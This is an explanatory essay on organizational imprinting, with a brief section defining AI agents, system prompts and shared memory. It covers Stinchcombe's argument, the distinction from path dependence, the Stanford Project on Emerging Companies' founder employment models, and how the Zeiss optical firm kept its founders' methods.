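# Founder imprinting and the persistence of founding conditions in organizations

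## What organizational imprinting means

Organizational imprinting is the process by which an organization takes on features, called imprints, during a short formative period, usually its founding, and keeps them after the conditions that produced them have changed. Sociologists and management scholars use the idea to explain why a firm still hires, promotes and settles arguments much as it did in its first years, even after its founders and the people they hired have gone. None of the current members chose these practices, and often none can say why the founders did. Turnover, the departure and replacement of members, should gradually end such practices. If they survive, they must have a carrier, which is something other than the original people that preserves them, such as a role, a rule, a trained successor or a stored file.

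AI collectives, groups of AI agents that share work, messages or memory, now raise a similar question. Do their first prompts, role structures and memories persist and resist correction as founders' choices do in firms?

### From hatchlings to industries

The term "imprinting" comes from the study of birds. In 1873 Douglas Spalding, a British naturalist, reported that newly hatched chicks would run after any moving thing they saw, whether a person or a hen. He also put hoods on some chicks before they could see. When he took the hoods off about four days later, the chicks fled from him. So chicks would attach themselves to almost anything, but only in their first few days. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz studied the same behavior in the 1930s and called it *Prägung*, German for "stamping". In *Theorizing Historical Processes*, Marquis (2019) recounts an experiment in which Lorenz put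 goslings in a box, away from both himself and their mother. Afterward they reliably followed whichever of the two they had met first after hatching.

The American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe made the corresponding argument about organizations in a 1965 essay. He never used the word "imprinting", which later readers attached to his work. *Social structure and organizations* (Stinchcombe, 2000), a reprint of the essay, defines an organization as a set of stable social relations that people deliberately create to keep accomplishing a specific goal. The definition includes political parties but excludes a campaign committee for one candidate, which people quickly put together for a single short-run purpose, and families, which serve many purposes.

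His argument begins with social technology, roughly the ways of organizing people that a society's laws, markets and training make available at a given time. Founders can only invent organizations that this technology allows. When a new form becomes possible and suits some purpose, founders tend to set up organizations of that kind in the same period. Because the form works well enough and becomes institutionalized, its basic structure changes little afterward. An organization's structure should therefore indicate roughly when its type first appeared.

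*Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010), another reprint of the argument, opens with the example of urban building. Specialized craftsmen, subcontractors for each craft, craft unions and contracts between builder and customer all developed together in European cities before the industrial revolution. This arrangement needed fairly dense settlement, guild-like bodies that took over the training of workers from families, courts to enforce contracts, and wage workers free to move between employers. Cities had these conditions, which farming societies normally lacked, and the building trade still has the form it took there.

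Stinchcombe also grouped American industries by the period in which they arose and compared their workforces in the mid-twentieth century. Industries that predated the factory, such as farming and retail trade, still relied on unpaid family members far more than later industries did. University fraternities were a clearer example because they all have much the same purpose. Students founded the national men's fraternities in three waves: around the 1840s at northern liberal arts colleges, just after the Civil War in the South, and from about 1900 to 1920 largely among students whom the older fraternities had excluded because of their race or religion. The fraternities from each wave kept characteristics that reflected where they were founded and which students they were founded for.

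All of this evidence concerns types of organization. An industry can look old-fashioned because every new firm copies existing ones, even if no firm has kept anything from its own founding. Most later studies, as Marquis notes, follow individual organizations. Only studies of that kind can distinguish copying from the persistence of a firm's own founding traits.

### A definition in three parts

By 2013 researchers were applying the word "imprinting" to so many different things that the organizational scholars Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik wrote a review to pull the work together. Their definition, quoted in full in *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting* (Favero, Finotto and Moretti, 2016), has three parts. An organization goes through a brief sensitive period when it is unusually open to outside influence. During that period it develops characteristics that reflect prominent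 features of its environment. Those characteristics then persist even though the environment changes significantly.

Each part could be false in a given case. Suppose a government passes a strict safety law. If thirty-year-old firms adopt the new inspection routines as quickly and thoroughly as firms founded that year, then founding was not a special time, and ordinary adaptation explains the routines. The claim that the environment at founding leaves its stamp on firms would be false if firms founded in the same place and year were no more alike than firms picked at random.

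Persistence is the hardest part to test, since much apparent persistence reflects a situation that hasn't changed. If a firm starts out poor and stays poor, its continued thrift isn't evidence of imprinting. There is an imprint to explain only if the firm stays thrifty after its finances improve. If it stops, the thrift was a response to its circumstances.

The image of a stamp also leaves out people's choices. Victoria Johnson, a sociologist who studied the founding of the Paris Opera, argued that founders select and combine elements of their surroundings, and that powerful outsiders support or thwart them. Favero and colleagues build on her account and object that the stamp metaphor makes a historical process look automatic. That seems right, and it means two firms founded in the same place at the same time may carry different imprints. But the definition becomes looser when founders, teams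 and existing organizations count as sources of imprints alongside the wider environment. The reviews that Favero and colleagues discuss found hundreds of possible sources, so a determined researcher can nearly always find something at the founding that resembles something in the present.

Marquis and Tilcsik allowed for sensitive periods after founding, and Marquis gives going public and changing the main line of business as typical examples. An organization can therefore take on new imprints later in its life. The old imprints may persist, sometimes with a new function, or they may deepen, decay, or combine with the new imprint into something that matches neither. Lorenz thought imprinting in birds was irreversible, but the organizational version does not include that claim.

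Allowing for sensitive periods after founding is sensible, but if researchers can label any moment when a firm changed as a sensitive period in hindsight, the first part of the definition can't be disproved. They have to specify in advance which transitions should matter, then show that firms absorb less from their surroundings between those transitions.

Favero and colleagues also criticize the method of many studies, which measure a trait at founding, measure an outcome years later, find a correlation and assume that imprinting connects the two. Imprinting would produce such a correlation, but so would any stable outside cause. For example, a firm whose local banks are always cautious will be thrifty in its first year and in its twentieth, even without an imprint. A convincing study therefore needs some evidence of what made the trait persist.

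### Why an old form survives

Stinchcombe gave three reasons why a form of organization might outlive the period that produced it. The simplest is that it may still be the most efficient way to do the job. In building, for example, every site is different and work comes in bursts, so hiring separate crafts by contract arguably suits a builder today about as well as it suited one in a medieval city.

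Tradition, vested interests and ideology are another reason founding arrangements persist. People defend the existing arrangement because they could lose their positions under a new one. Over time they also develop a justification for it, and what started as a convenience comes to be seen as the proper way to do things. *Social structure and the founding of organizations* attributes the survival of craft building to both these forces and efficiency, without saying how much each contributes.

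The remaining reason is a lack of competition. A form can survive without being better than the alternatives if no rival can take its customers, members or funds. A fraternity with a house on campus and loyal alumni, for example, can last a very long time even if it is not the best way for students to live together.

These reasons do not fit the 2013 definition equally well. If a form lasts because it is still the best one available, the conditions that matter to it have hardly changed and a new founder would choose it again, so its persistence is weak evidence of imprinting at best. Comparing new entrants with old firms provides a rough test. If newcomers to an industry organize themselves as the old firms do, efficiency could explain the similarity, but so could imitation. If newcomers organize differently and the old firms stay as they were, efficiency looks like a much less likely explanation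 than tradition or shelter from competition. Structural inertia theory, developed later, adds that trying to change an organization's core features can itself endanger the organization.

### Path dependence and cohort effects

Path dependence and cohort effects also connect an organization's present to its past, and writers often confuse them with imprinting. Path dependence is a process in which positive feedback amplifies small early events until alternatives become hard to reach. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned it, so manufacturers built it, which gave the next typists reason to learn it, and it has lasted for more than a century although more efficient layouts exist. *Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2009) divides the process into three phases. At first the choice is fairly open. Then a decision sets off self-reinforcing feedback,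 which narrows the options. Finally the organization locks in, and even newcomers reproduce the pattern. A cohort effect is a similarity among organizations of the same age that comes from shared experiences and is reinforced by shared memories.

An invented firm shows how the three differ. Two engineers start Tarn Instruments in 1990, during a recession, to make laboratory scales. Every purchase above fifty dollars needs two signatures. By 2020 Tarn is rich and both engineers have left, but the rule is still in force.

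If this is imprinting, the rule reflects how scarce cash was when Tarn started. It was fully formed within about the first year, and people at Tarn then absorbed it as the normal way to buy things. Its influence has since held steady or faded a little. Other firms that started in that recession should also have tight purchasing rules, and firms that started in the boom a few years later should have looser ones. The rule also should not need later events to reinforce it, because in Marquis's comparison an imprint keeps its influence with or without them.

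If the two-signature rule is a case of path dependence, the recession may have had nothing to do with it. Perhaps both engineers happened to be at the desk when the first order went out, and both signed. One signature would have worked just as well, and nobody could have predicted that two would become the rule. The bookkeeper then drew up a form with two lines, the accounting software copied the form, the auditors based their checks on the software, and new managers learned the procedure. Each addition increased the advantage of keeping two signatures over switching to one. The rule should therefore have been trivial to abolish in 1991, a nuisance in 2000 and a major project in 2020. If the company replaced the form, the software and the checks together, the rule should end.

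A cohort account explains Tarn by what it shares with other firms founded in 1990. They went through the recession soon after they were founded, the boom of the late 1990s as small established businesses, and the financial crisis of 2008 when they were about eighteen years old. Tarn should resemble them generally, in how it borrows and hires as well as how it buys, and the resemblance should depend on those later experiences. If Tarn had moved in 1995 to a country that escaped the crisis, it should have become less like them. On the imprinting account, the move would have made little difference to the two signatures.

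According to Sydow and colleagues, the main difference between imprinting and path dependence is that an imprinted pattern is ready-made at the start, while a path is shaped by a process that nobody can foresee. A later article, *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2020), adds that under imprinting theory every organization keeps something of its founding phase, whereas path dependence is the exception and requires escalation.

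Both can be true of the same rule. The recession may explain why Tarn began with two signatures, and the forms and software may explain why they became harder to drop. Marquis thinks many historical effects combine the two in this way. Even the classic cases of path dependence often started with more than an accident. For example, the VHS video standard beat its rival Betamax after Matsushita, the company behind VHS, made a deal with the major Hollywood studios. Whether the past's influence strengthens or weakens over the years is therefore a better guide to which process is at work than how that influence began.

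The mechanisms of imprinting and cohort effects are also hard to separate. Marquis treats collective memory as a mechanism of cohort effects, but *How Imprints Transcend Era and Terra* (2026), on German firms whose past leaders supported Hitler, argues that an imprint can last partly through memory that people outside the firm keep alive.

In a talk titled *How Does History Matter for Organizations?*, Marquis (2022) compared imprinting with path dependence using patents from US public companies between 1981 and 2010. He reported that the founding environment and the founding inventors had strong, lasting effects on how firms patented. Once he and his collaborators accounted for these founding conditions, the apparent effects of path dependence became much weaker, though they did not vanish. Some earlier findings of path dependence may therefore reflect imprinting. The result covers only patenting,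 in firms that had survived long enough to go public.

The labels get more confusing in research on startups, where some researchers call their own findings path dependence. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) studied 100 young technology firms in the San Francisco Bay Area and found that founders' blueprints, meaning their premises about employment, shaped later personnel policies. It took this as a sign of "strong path dependence". *Building the iron cage* (Baron and colleagues, 1999) described the same results as both an enduring imprint and support for path dependence. *Founding the Future* (Beckman and Burton, 2008) has path dependence in its subtitle and the "lasting imprint of founders" in its summary. Sydow and colleagues cite this last article as an example of loose usage.

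On the stricter usage, most of this is imprinting, since the predictor in each case is something the founders brought with them or set up at the start. But there is also a case for calling it path dependence. Baron and colleagues point out that personnel practices support one another. A firm that spends heavily on training gains more from screening applicants carefully, and vice versa. Sydow and colleagues count such complementarity as a possible cause of path dependence, but they require more than a good fit between practices. The advantage must keep growing until switching becomes nearly impossible, and a startup study would have to show that growth to establish path dependence.

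The newest framework, presented in *History Matters for Organizations* (Marquis and Qiao, 2025), separates short junctures, when organizations develop lasting structures and routines, from the longer periods that follow, when the influence of the past may strengthen, hold steady or weaken. Combining the two yields six types of historical influence, including imprinting, path dependence and the cohort effect. The framework is useful because it leads researchers to examine what happened after the founding as well as the founding itself.

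### The parts of an AI collective

The founding conditions of an AI collective consist largely of text and software. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser and deciding what to do next from the results. Before any task, it receives a system prompt, which is a set of standing text instructions that may define its role, goals and limits. The scaffold is the software around the models that assigns roles, passes messages, supplies tools and stores results. Shared memory consists of the notes, files and records that agents write and later agents read. For example, a company might write a system prompt that makes one agent a reviewer, have the scaffold send it all the code the other agents produce, and keep its verdicts in a shared file. Stinchcombe's distinction between a political party and a campaign committee also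 applies here. A group of agents that disbands after one job is too short-lived to show persistence, but a group that runs for months, with new agents reading the notes of agents long since shut down, has turnover and carriers much as a firm does.

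## How founders' employment models shaped Silicon Valley startups

The best-known evidence that founders leave a lasting mark on their firms comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which the Stanford professors James Baron and Michael Hannan started in 1994. Research on personnel practices had mostly looked at older, established companies, where it was hard to find out how those practices began. Baron, Hannan and their colleague Diane Burton wanted to study firms while they could still interview the founders.

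### How the project worked

Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) report in *Labor Pains* that the researchers used two commercial directories to list 676 Silicon Valley technology firms that were no more than ten years old and had at least ten employees. They set the age limit because people forget, and the size limit because very small firms have little need for personnel policies. They approached 250 of these firms, deliberately oversampling young firms and large ones, and 109 agreed to take part. In 1995 they added 64 more, including 22 very young firms found through the local business press. Most of the firms worked in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors or medical technology. Because they all hired from much the same labor market under the same state laws, differences between them were less likely to have external causes.

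The typical firm was six years old when MBA and doctoral students first visited to conduct interviews. They spent about 45 minutes with the current CEO, an hour with a founder and an hour and a half with whoever ran personnel. They asked the founder whether they had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked the CEO the same question about the present. Baron and colleagues report in *The Road Taken* that about two-thirds of the founders in the first round could describe some model for managing people. One founder called models "a source of failure for start-ups" and thought a company should succeed first and work out its model afterward.

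A few more young firms joined the study in 1997 and 1998. Hannan, Baron and colleagues then used public records to follow the firms until June 2001, noting which ones failed, went public or were acquired (*Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, 2006).

### Five recurring models

The interviewers didn't offer founders any categories. The researchers read the transcripts and found that founders differed on three points, which together make up an employment model, or blueprint.

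Founders' employment models differed on three points. The first was attachment, or why people would stay. Some founders counted on interesting work. Others wanted the firm to feel like a family, which the researchers labeled "love" (one founder fondly remembered Bill Hewlett flipping hamburgers at the Hewlett-Packard picnic). A few thought money was enough ("you work, you get paid"). The second point was selection. Founders hired for the skills a job needed immediately, for long-term potential, or for fit with the others. The third was control. Founders expected to rely on peers and a shared culture, on the standards professionals learn in training, on formal procedures, or on watching people themselves.

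Three kinds of attachment, three of selection and four of control give 36 possible combinations. Five of them became the project's basic models.

| Model | Why people stay | How the firm selects them | What controls the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Peers and culture |
| Commitment | Love | Fit with the group | Peers and culture |
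| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | Direct supervision |

In *The Company They Keep*, Burton (2001) found that 88 of 154 founders gave answers that exactly matched one of the five basic employment models. Another 64 differed from at least one model on only one point. This second figure is weaker evidence for the models than it seems, because 23 of the 31 other combinations of answers also differ from a basic model on only one point.

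Her counts also allow a stricter test, which compares them with what we would expect if founders had answered the three questions independently, with each answer as popular as it really was. Work, skills and peer control were the most popular answers, so about 40 founders would have matched the engineering model by chance, and 50 did. The bureaucratic model was also barely more common than chance would predict. In the other three models, the answers do seem to go together. There were 13 star founders when chance would predict about two, 11 commitment founders when it would predict about four, and six autocrats when it would predict fewer than two.

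The coders also used the engineering model as their default. When a founder named several reasons why people would stay and didn't rank them, the coders recorded "work", and they defaulted to "skills" and "peer control" in a similar way. Some of the firms coded as engineering may therefore have had founders with no strong views.

The project's first papers, which covered the first 100 firms, used only four models: star, engineering, commitment and factory. They didn't treat direct supervision as a separate kind of control. A founder with the factory model relied on pay to keep people and on managers and rules to direct them. Later papers dropped the factory model and added autocracy and bureaucracy. The first papers would have classified a firm that the later papers call a bureaucracy as engineering, because its founder relied on interesting work and didn't use professional control. This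 difference in classification affects what the project found about stability.

### Why practices come in bundles

Firms adopt employment practices in bundles partly because the practices support one another, as careful screening and heavy training do. Baron and colleagues add that a consistent set of practices is easier to learn. Employees can work out what the firm expects of them, and applicants can tell before joining whether they would like it there. Consistency is also easier for the founder, because it is hard to believe both that employees are trustworthy and that they need constant watching.

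People also understand a workplace faster when it resembles something they already know. A star firm works much like a university laboratory, and a commitment firm works much like a family. The commitment model was especially common when relatives or friends of the founders were key partners in starting the company. Five-sixths of those firms adopted it, compared with fewer than 30% of firms overall.

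Not every founder's employment practices were consistent. One family business hired mainly from the surrounding neighborhood and its church community, and expected employees to do any job that needed doing. Yet it required a salesman who lived and sold in Palo Alto to drive some thirty miles every morning to check in at the office by eight.

### Where founders got their models

Industry explains much of the difference in which employment model firms started with. By Burton's count, 11 of the 26 medical and research firms began with the star model, compared with 2 of the 128 others. The medical and research firms recruited many of their founders and scientists from universities, and the founders seem to have brought the university's way of working with them. Industry also has to be ruled out as the reason a firm keeps its model, because a biotechnology firm that still has the star model after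 six years may have kept it because it is still in biotechnology.

Employment models also varied within industries. Burton compared founders who followed the usual model for their industry with those whose model differed from it on two or three points and matched none of the other basic models. These unusual models came from experienced founders. Each additional founder who had been a senior manager made an unusual model about four times as likely, relative to the usual one, and each with a background in sales, marketing or finance had a similar effect. Founders who planned to compete on marketing, service or low cost rather than technology were also much more likely to choose an unusual model. Only about two dozen firms had such models, so the sizes of these effects are rough. Burton detected no effect from venture capitalists, but that test left out 54 firms because of missing answers.

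In the interviews, some founders said they had given no thought to an employment model. Others picked one because they thought it would attract the right people or suit their product. A third group chose on principle, and many of them were reacting against places where they had worked.

Founders can react against a former employer, but they can also bring habits from it. Ahn and Greve (2024), in *Cultural Spawning*, argue that founders carry parts of their old employer's culture into their startups, to a degree that depends on the founder and the culture. *Falling Not Far from the Tree* (2019) found that a startup's practices overlapped almost 10% more with those of its founder's former employer than with those of other established firms. Founders were more likely to bring practices that suited a startup and were clearly defined. The difference in overlap is modest, but it suggests that part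 of a firm's founding pattern can come from its founder's previous employer.

Most startups have more than one founder, and co-founders may have learned different habits. Ahn, in *Agreeing to Be Different*, proposes that co-founders from dissimilar workplaces settle disagreements by falling back on the culture everyone already takes for granted. That would fit Burton's finding that larger founding teams stayed closer to their industry's usual model.

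### What the founder's model predicted

For *The Road Taken*, Baron and colleagues asked when, if ever, each firm had adopted each of 25 personnel practices, from newsletters to stock options. For the 69 firms with enough information, they estimated the hazard of adoption, the rate at which firms without a practice took it up, controlling for industry, age and current number of employees. When a firm adopted personnel policies depended largely on its growth and much less on its age, but the founder's model still made a detectable difference for 18 of the 25 practices.

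The differences mostly fit the founders' employment models. Star firms introduced stock options at about three times the rate of factory firms and were also quicker to adopt agreements protecting intellectual property or limiting work for competitors. Both practices help to keep a few valuable scientists from leaving. Commitment firms started newsletters at about nine times the rate of factory firms and background checks at about six times, as one might expect if their founders hoped people would stay for many years. These estimates are very imprecise because there were so few firms. For newsletters, the data are consistent with anything from about twice the rate to more than forty times.

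Of the 75 comparisons behind the count of 18 practices, 30 were statistically significant at the lenient 10% level. Chance alone would produce about eight, so the founder's model did have some predictive power. But all the comparisons were with factory firms, which were slow to adopt almost every practice. Part of the finding may be that founders who see a job as work in exchange for pay put little effort into personnel policies. There is less evidence that the other three models had effects on firms that differed from one another.

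It is harder to tell whether the founder's employment model affected how soon a firm hired a full-time personnel manager. One firm hired a personnel manager as its fourth employee. Another passed 300 employees with only the founder and an assistant handling personnel matters, until it lost out on a major government contract for breaking equal-employment rules. Firms with any of the other models hired a personnel manager at eight or more times the rate of factory firms. But when Baron and colleagues also controlled for the founder's business strategy, the difference shrank to two or three times and was no longer statistically significant. They still describe the effect of the founder's model as strong and independent, which seems too confident. Founders tended to choose a strategy and an employment model together, so a sample of 67 firms can't really separate the two effects.

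*Labor Pains*, by Baron and colleagues, reports that firms that began with the star or commitment model were also more likely to replace the founder with a new CEO, and did so sooner. Baron and colleagues suggest that the founders of these firms had especially personal ties to early employees. Star founders had often recruited their scientists through prior connections, and commitment founders were like the head of a family.

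In *Building the iron cage*, Baron and his co-authors measured bureaucracy by managerial intensity, roughly how much managerial and administrative overhead a firm carries. Firms whose founders had a bureaucratic model later had higher managerial intensity than otherwise similar firms, and the difference was clearest when they were compared with commitment firms. Burton notes that a companion paper, *Engineering Bureaucracy*, linked the founder's model to how bureaucratic the firm became.

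Firms with a higher proportion of women in their first year also became less bureaucratic, as measured by managerial intensity. A reader's summary on AcaWiki of the study by Baron and his co-authors gives an estimate of about 80% as much managerial intensity for a firm with 25% more women. This figure deserves some caution because the summary doesn't specify whether the 25% means percentage points, and its writer mistakenly thought the founders were all Stanford graduates. The researchers had not predicted the direction of the effect because existing theories conflicted, so the result is better evidence that the first workforce matters than of why it matters.

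### Could the founders have misremembered?

Everything above relies on founders' accounts, typically given some six years later, of what they were thinking at the start. A founder whose company now has thick procedure manuals might sincerely remember always believing in procedures. The recalled model would then seem to predict the manuals only because the manuals had shaped the founder's memory.

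The founder's recalled model was strongly related to managerial intensity at the time of the interviews, but the current CEO's model was not. This is the researchers' best evidence against the possibility that people adjusted their accounts to fit the firm as it was when they were interviewed. If they had, CEOs describing the present should have matched the firm's current administration better than founders describing the past.

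This test is clever but inconclusive. A CEO who arrived last year may describe the firm he hopes to build, which need not match its current staffing. The founder could still be inferring the firm's past from its present. The result makes it unlikely that everyone revised their accounts in the same way, but it can't show that founders remembered correctly, and it concerns only one outcome.

Other checks in *The Road Taken* give some reason to trust the founders' recollections. At 82% of the firms, different people described the founding and reported on personnel practices, and Baron and colleagues got much the same results whether a firm had one informant or several. If memories drift toward the present, the founder's model should also have matched current practices better in older firms, where there had been more time for drift, but the match was no better. Some founders even admitted that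 their original ideas had been naive. In *Labor Pains*, Baron and colleagues call their conclusions about changes of model "suggestive, not definitive", which seems about right. Stronger evidence would require interviewing founders in the first weeks and again years later.

### Who kept the founder's model

For 156 firms, Hannan and colleagues could compare the founder's model with that of the CEO at the time of the interviews. The two were in the same category in 94 firms, or 60%. If the models were unrelated, about 30% would have matched by chance, so there was real continuity. Yet the researchers also report that 49% of the firms had changed the founder's blueprint.

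Both figures are correct because they count different things. The 60% counts matches by category, and there were six categories: the five basic models and a leftover category for the other 31 combinations. In 48 of the 94 matching firms, both the founder and the CEO were in the leftover category, where they could still disagree. For example, both might hire for skills and rely on peer control, but the founder might expect people to stay out of love for the firm while the CEO relied on money to keep them. Both would still be in the leftover category.

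In 49% of the firms, the founder and the CEO differed on at least one of the three points. These include the 62 firms that changed category and another 13 or 14 that changed within the leftover category.

| Founder's model | Firms | CEO in the same category | Where the others went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 11 | 7 (64%) | 4 leftover |
| Star | 13 | 6 (46%) | 5 leftover, 1 engineering, 1 bureaucracy |
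| Engineering | 49 | 25 (51%) | 12 bureaucracy, 11 leftover, 1 autocracy |
| Bureaucracy | 8 | 5 (63%) | 2 engineering, 1 leftover |
| Autocracy | 5 | 3 (60%) | 2 leftover |
| Leftover | 70 | 48 (69%) | 9 engineering, 8 bureaucracy, 3 commitment, 1 star, 1 autocracy |

Of the 86 firms that began with one of the five basic models, 46 (53%) still had it. Twelve of the 49 engineering firms switched to bureaucracy, by far the most common change between basic models. Growth would push many firms to make this switch, and it is a small one because the two models differ only in control. The firm still attracts people with interesting work and hires them for their skills, but it now relies on procedures instead of having colleagues monitor each other.

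The old four-model scheme would not have shown this switch, because it classified both kinds of firm as engineering. This may partly explain why an early analysis of the first 100 firms found the engineering model more stable than the star and commitment models. In the later table, commitment firms kept their model more often than engineering firms did, although there were only 11 commitment firms.

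Firms mostly grew into bureaucracy. Of the 26 firms whose CEOs described a bureaucracy, only five had founders who intended one. By contrast, no firm that began with another of the five basic models later adopted the star or commitment model, and only four firms moved to either one from the leftover category. Perhaps a firm can add procedures at any age but finds it hard to develop a family-like culture later. If so, that would be good evidence that founding is a sensitive period for some features and not for others, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

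The table also doesn't show that in many firms the founder was still the CEO, so the same person described both models. In *Labor Pains*, Baron and colleagues report that the two models matched on all three points in 64.3% of the firms still run by a founder, but in only 23.6% of those where someone else had taken over. Even the lower figure overstates the continuity, since about 14% would have matched if each new CEO had picked a model at random from those of all the founders. The founder's departure may not have caused the change in model, because investors who want a different kind of company often start by replacing the CEO.

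The result on managerial intensity helps reconcile this with imprinting. The firm's administration still followed the founder's ideas when it had no detectable connection to the current CEO's. So if the recollections are accurate, the founder's influence lasted through the organization itself, probably through the jobs, rules and early employees the founder had left behind. The project didn't track these separately, so it can't show which of them preserved it.

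The sample is also biased toward survivors, because the researchers could only include firms that had lasted long enough to reach ten employees. Hannan and colleagues found that firms that changed their model were more likely to fail later, so some early changers had probably failed before anyone could interview them. Their absence would make founding models look more durable than they are.

### How many years the evidence covers

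This project cannot show that founding patterns persist over many decades. Most of its firms were founded between 1982 and 1994, so even the oldest of these were less than twenty years old when the tracking stopped in June 2001. By then 100 of the project's firms, more than half, no longer existed as independent companies, 70 of them because they had been acquired.

The evidence on the models covers an even shorter time. The researchers recorded each firm's model at only two points, the founding and the interview, usually about six years apart. After the interviews they tracked what happened to the firms, but not how the firms managed people. No later round filled this gap, since the 2006 study was the last of about ten papers from the project, according to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2007).

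GitHub, which makes software tools, was proud of having no bosses for its first seven years, but in 2015 it introduced managers, layers of hierarchy and standard job titles (Alexy, Poetz and colleagues, 2021). A researcher who visited in its sixth year would have found the founding model intact. The game company Valve, by contrast, had kept its design without managers for more than two decades. But that design has only two levels, the founder, who is also the CEO, and everyone else, so it isn't yet clear whether it would outlast him.

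## How the Zeiss company kept its founders' methods after they were gone

The German optical company Carl Zeiss, founded in 1846, is old enough to test whether a founding pattern can outlive everyone who set it. Becker (2025), in *Mechanisms of organizational imprinting*, used more than 300 documents from the archives of Zeiss and its sister company, the glassmaker Schott, to trace how two men's convictions about making microscopes became lasting features of the firm. His study runs to 1990, by which time the firm had been through two world wars and the Nazi dictatorship and had spent 45 years split into separate East and West German companies.

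### Precision and calculation

Carl Zeiss opened his workshop in Jena, a university town in central Germany, and was strict about precision from the start. When he took the exam for his optician's license in 1846, he complained that the questions lacked mathematical accuracy. About forty years later he was still inspecting work on the shop floor every day. On one of these rounds he examined some microscope stands without a word, had the man who made them carry them to the anvil, and smashed them one by one with a heavy hammer, after which the worker left the firm.

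Zeiss also believed that science should replace trial and error in designing lenses. According to the German newspaper Politik & Kultur, craftsmen made a microscope objective, the group of lenses nearest the specimen, by trying different lenses together until the image was good. No two objectives were alike. Zeiss wanted to calculate the design in advance, but nobody knew how. In 1850 he asked a local mathematician, F. W. Barfuß, to work out a method, but Barfuß died four years later without finding one. In 1865 he approached Ernst Abbe, a physicist in his mid-twenties at the University of Jena.

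Abbe joined the firm the next year. By 1872 he had a theory that let him specify every part of an objective before anyone ground the glass. He redesigned the firm's whole range, and the firm stated in that year's price list that all its microscope optics were based on his calculations. He became a co-owner in 1876 and took charge when Zeiss died in 1888.

Becker uses the word "blueprints" for the methods of Zeiss and Abbe, high-precision manufacturing and design by calculation, whereas the Stanford project used it for founders' ideas about managing employees. Zeiss and Abbe had firm views on how to make a microscope but no particular model of how to organize a company. Their views on making microscopes ended up shaping which jobs existed, whom the firm hired and what it sold.

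Much of the way the original workshop operated did not last. For about the first 25 years, each worker made a complete instrument, and for about four decades the firm made only microscopes. Both practices had ended by the early 1890s. The organization that lasted took shape between 1872 and 1889, when the firm grew from fewer than 40 employees to more than 350. Becker treats this change from craft to science as a second sensitive period, so much of what he calls imprinting by founders came from a partner who joined twenty years after the founding.

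### Decisions, teaching and example

Becker identifies four mechanisms that turned the blueprints into features of the firm: early decisions, teaching, role modeling and formalized rules.

Most of the early decisions divided up work that one person had previously done alone. Zeiss and Abbe separated design from manufacturing, and Abbe then divided design into calculation and technical drawing. At first he did all the calculations and drawings himself. He brought in others to do calculations from 1879 and drawings during the 1880s, then grouped these specialists into offices. The company had a drawing office by 1893 and two calculation offices by 1899.

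When later managers needed more capacity, they added offices of the same kind. The firm had seven drawing offices by 1934 and five calculation offices by 1943. Managers could make each small addition without reconsidering whether calculation should be a separate job, which is probably how an early division of labor lasts without anyone defending it.

Decisions about hiring and products reinforced each other. August Löber, whom Zeiss hired as his first employee in 1847, had an exceptional feel for precision. Between 1898 and 1902 the firm hired seventeen scientists, most of them physicists. When Abbe expanded into camera lenses, binoculars and astronomical instruments, he chose products that could use the firm's existing scientific results. His successor, Siegfried Czapski, explained that a new product's expected profit mattered less than whether it would use and develop the firm's scientific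 skills. Such products gave the firm a reason to hire more scientists. This pattern looks more like path dependence than a simple imprint, because each round of hiring and product development made the next more likely.

Teaching passed on skills and standards that could not be written into an organization chart. Löber taught many of the optical workers, who taught others, and Abbe called him the direct or indirect teacher of them all. From 1890 Abbe also trained a circle of young scientists who became known as the "Abbe school". One of them, Max Fischer, had to answer Abbe's questions about the business for two hours a day for two years. Abbe reviewed every task and even considered how each of Fischer's letters would affect its recipient. He abruptly ended the sessions once he was convinced that Fischer would handle matters as Abbe himself would have.

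Fischer worked with Abbe for thirteen years. According to a document in the archive, he afterward knew in any new situation what Abbe would have approved of. If so, he could preserve Abbe's approach more flexibly than a written rule, because he could apply it to cases Abbe had never considered. But admirers often say this about loyal pupils, so the document may exaggerate. Some outside evidence suggests that the firm's precision outlasted Abbe, who died in 1905. In 1925 Albert Einstein argued that only Zeiss could make a gyroscope design under discussion accurately enough.

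Becker's main example of role modeling is the job of top manager. Abbe did scientific work, reorganized the factory and ran the business. Shortly before he retired, even trivial matters still came to his desk, because nobody could persuade him to add a layer of management. His successors defined their own jobs just as broadly. Rudolf Straubel, a physicist who sat on the management board from 1903 to 1933, attributed his involvement in many parts of the business to "Abbe's spirit". Between 1919 and 1940, board members took part in 27% of patents and almost 30% of the microscope department's development projects.

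Straubel belonged to the Abbe school, so he had both Abbe's teaching and his example. From 1896, a written rule also required board members to keep working in their own fields. Any of the three could explain why Straubel, a physicist, continued to do physics while running a large company. A study of one firm can't separate their effects, but having all three may have made the pattern more durable, since it could survive the loss of any one.

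### What the statutes required

In 1889 Abbe set up the Carl Zeiss Foundation, which became the firm's sole owner in 1891. According to Demel's *In Good Company?*, he convinced his business partners that a successful company operates best without personal owners. The founding charter had 17 paragraphs and the statutes of 1896 had 122, according to *Statute*, the Carl Zeiss Foundation's short history of these documents. Abbe also wrote a 58-page commentary giving his reasons. *Ernst Abbe's Scientific Management* (Buenstorf and Murmann, 2003) describes the statutes and commentary as an early theory of how a science-based firm can stay ahead of its competitors, with detailed instructions about the firm's activities, organization and labor relations.

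Four sections protected the link between the business and science:

- Section 26 required at least one member of the management board to be an expert in a science relevant to the firm.
- Section 28 required board members to continue regular work in their own fields after their appointment.
- Section 35 limited the firm to optics, glass technology, instruments and related industries that kept technology and science closely connected. It permanently banned other kinds of business, even as investments.
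- Section 42 made contributing to scientific progress one of the firm's objectives, alongside making a profit.

In his commentary, Abbe said the rules were meant to fix for the future, and specify more precisely, what the firm was already doing without formal rules. By 1896 he had been designing microscope objectives by calculation for more than twenty years, so the rules didn't create the pattern. The firm's later adherence to them is also weak evidence that they preserved it, because a firm whose managers are nearly all physicists will have a scientist on its board whether or not a rule requires one.

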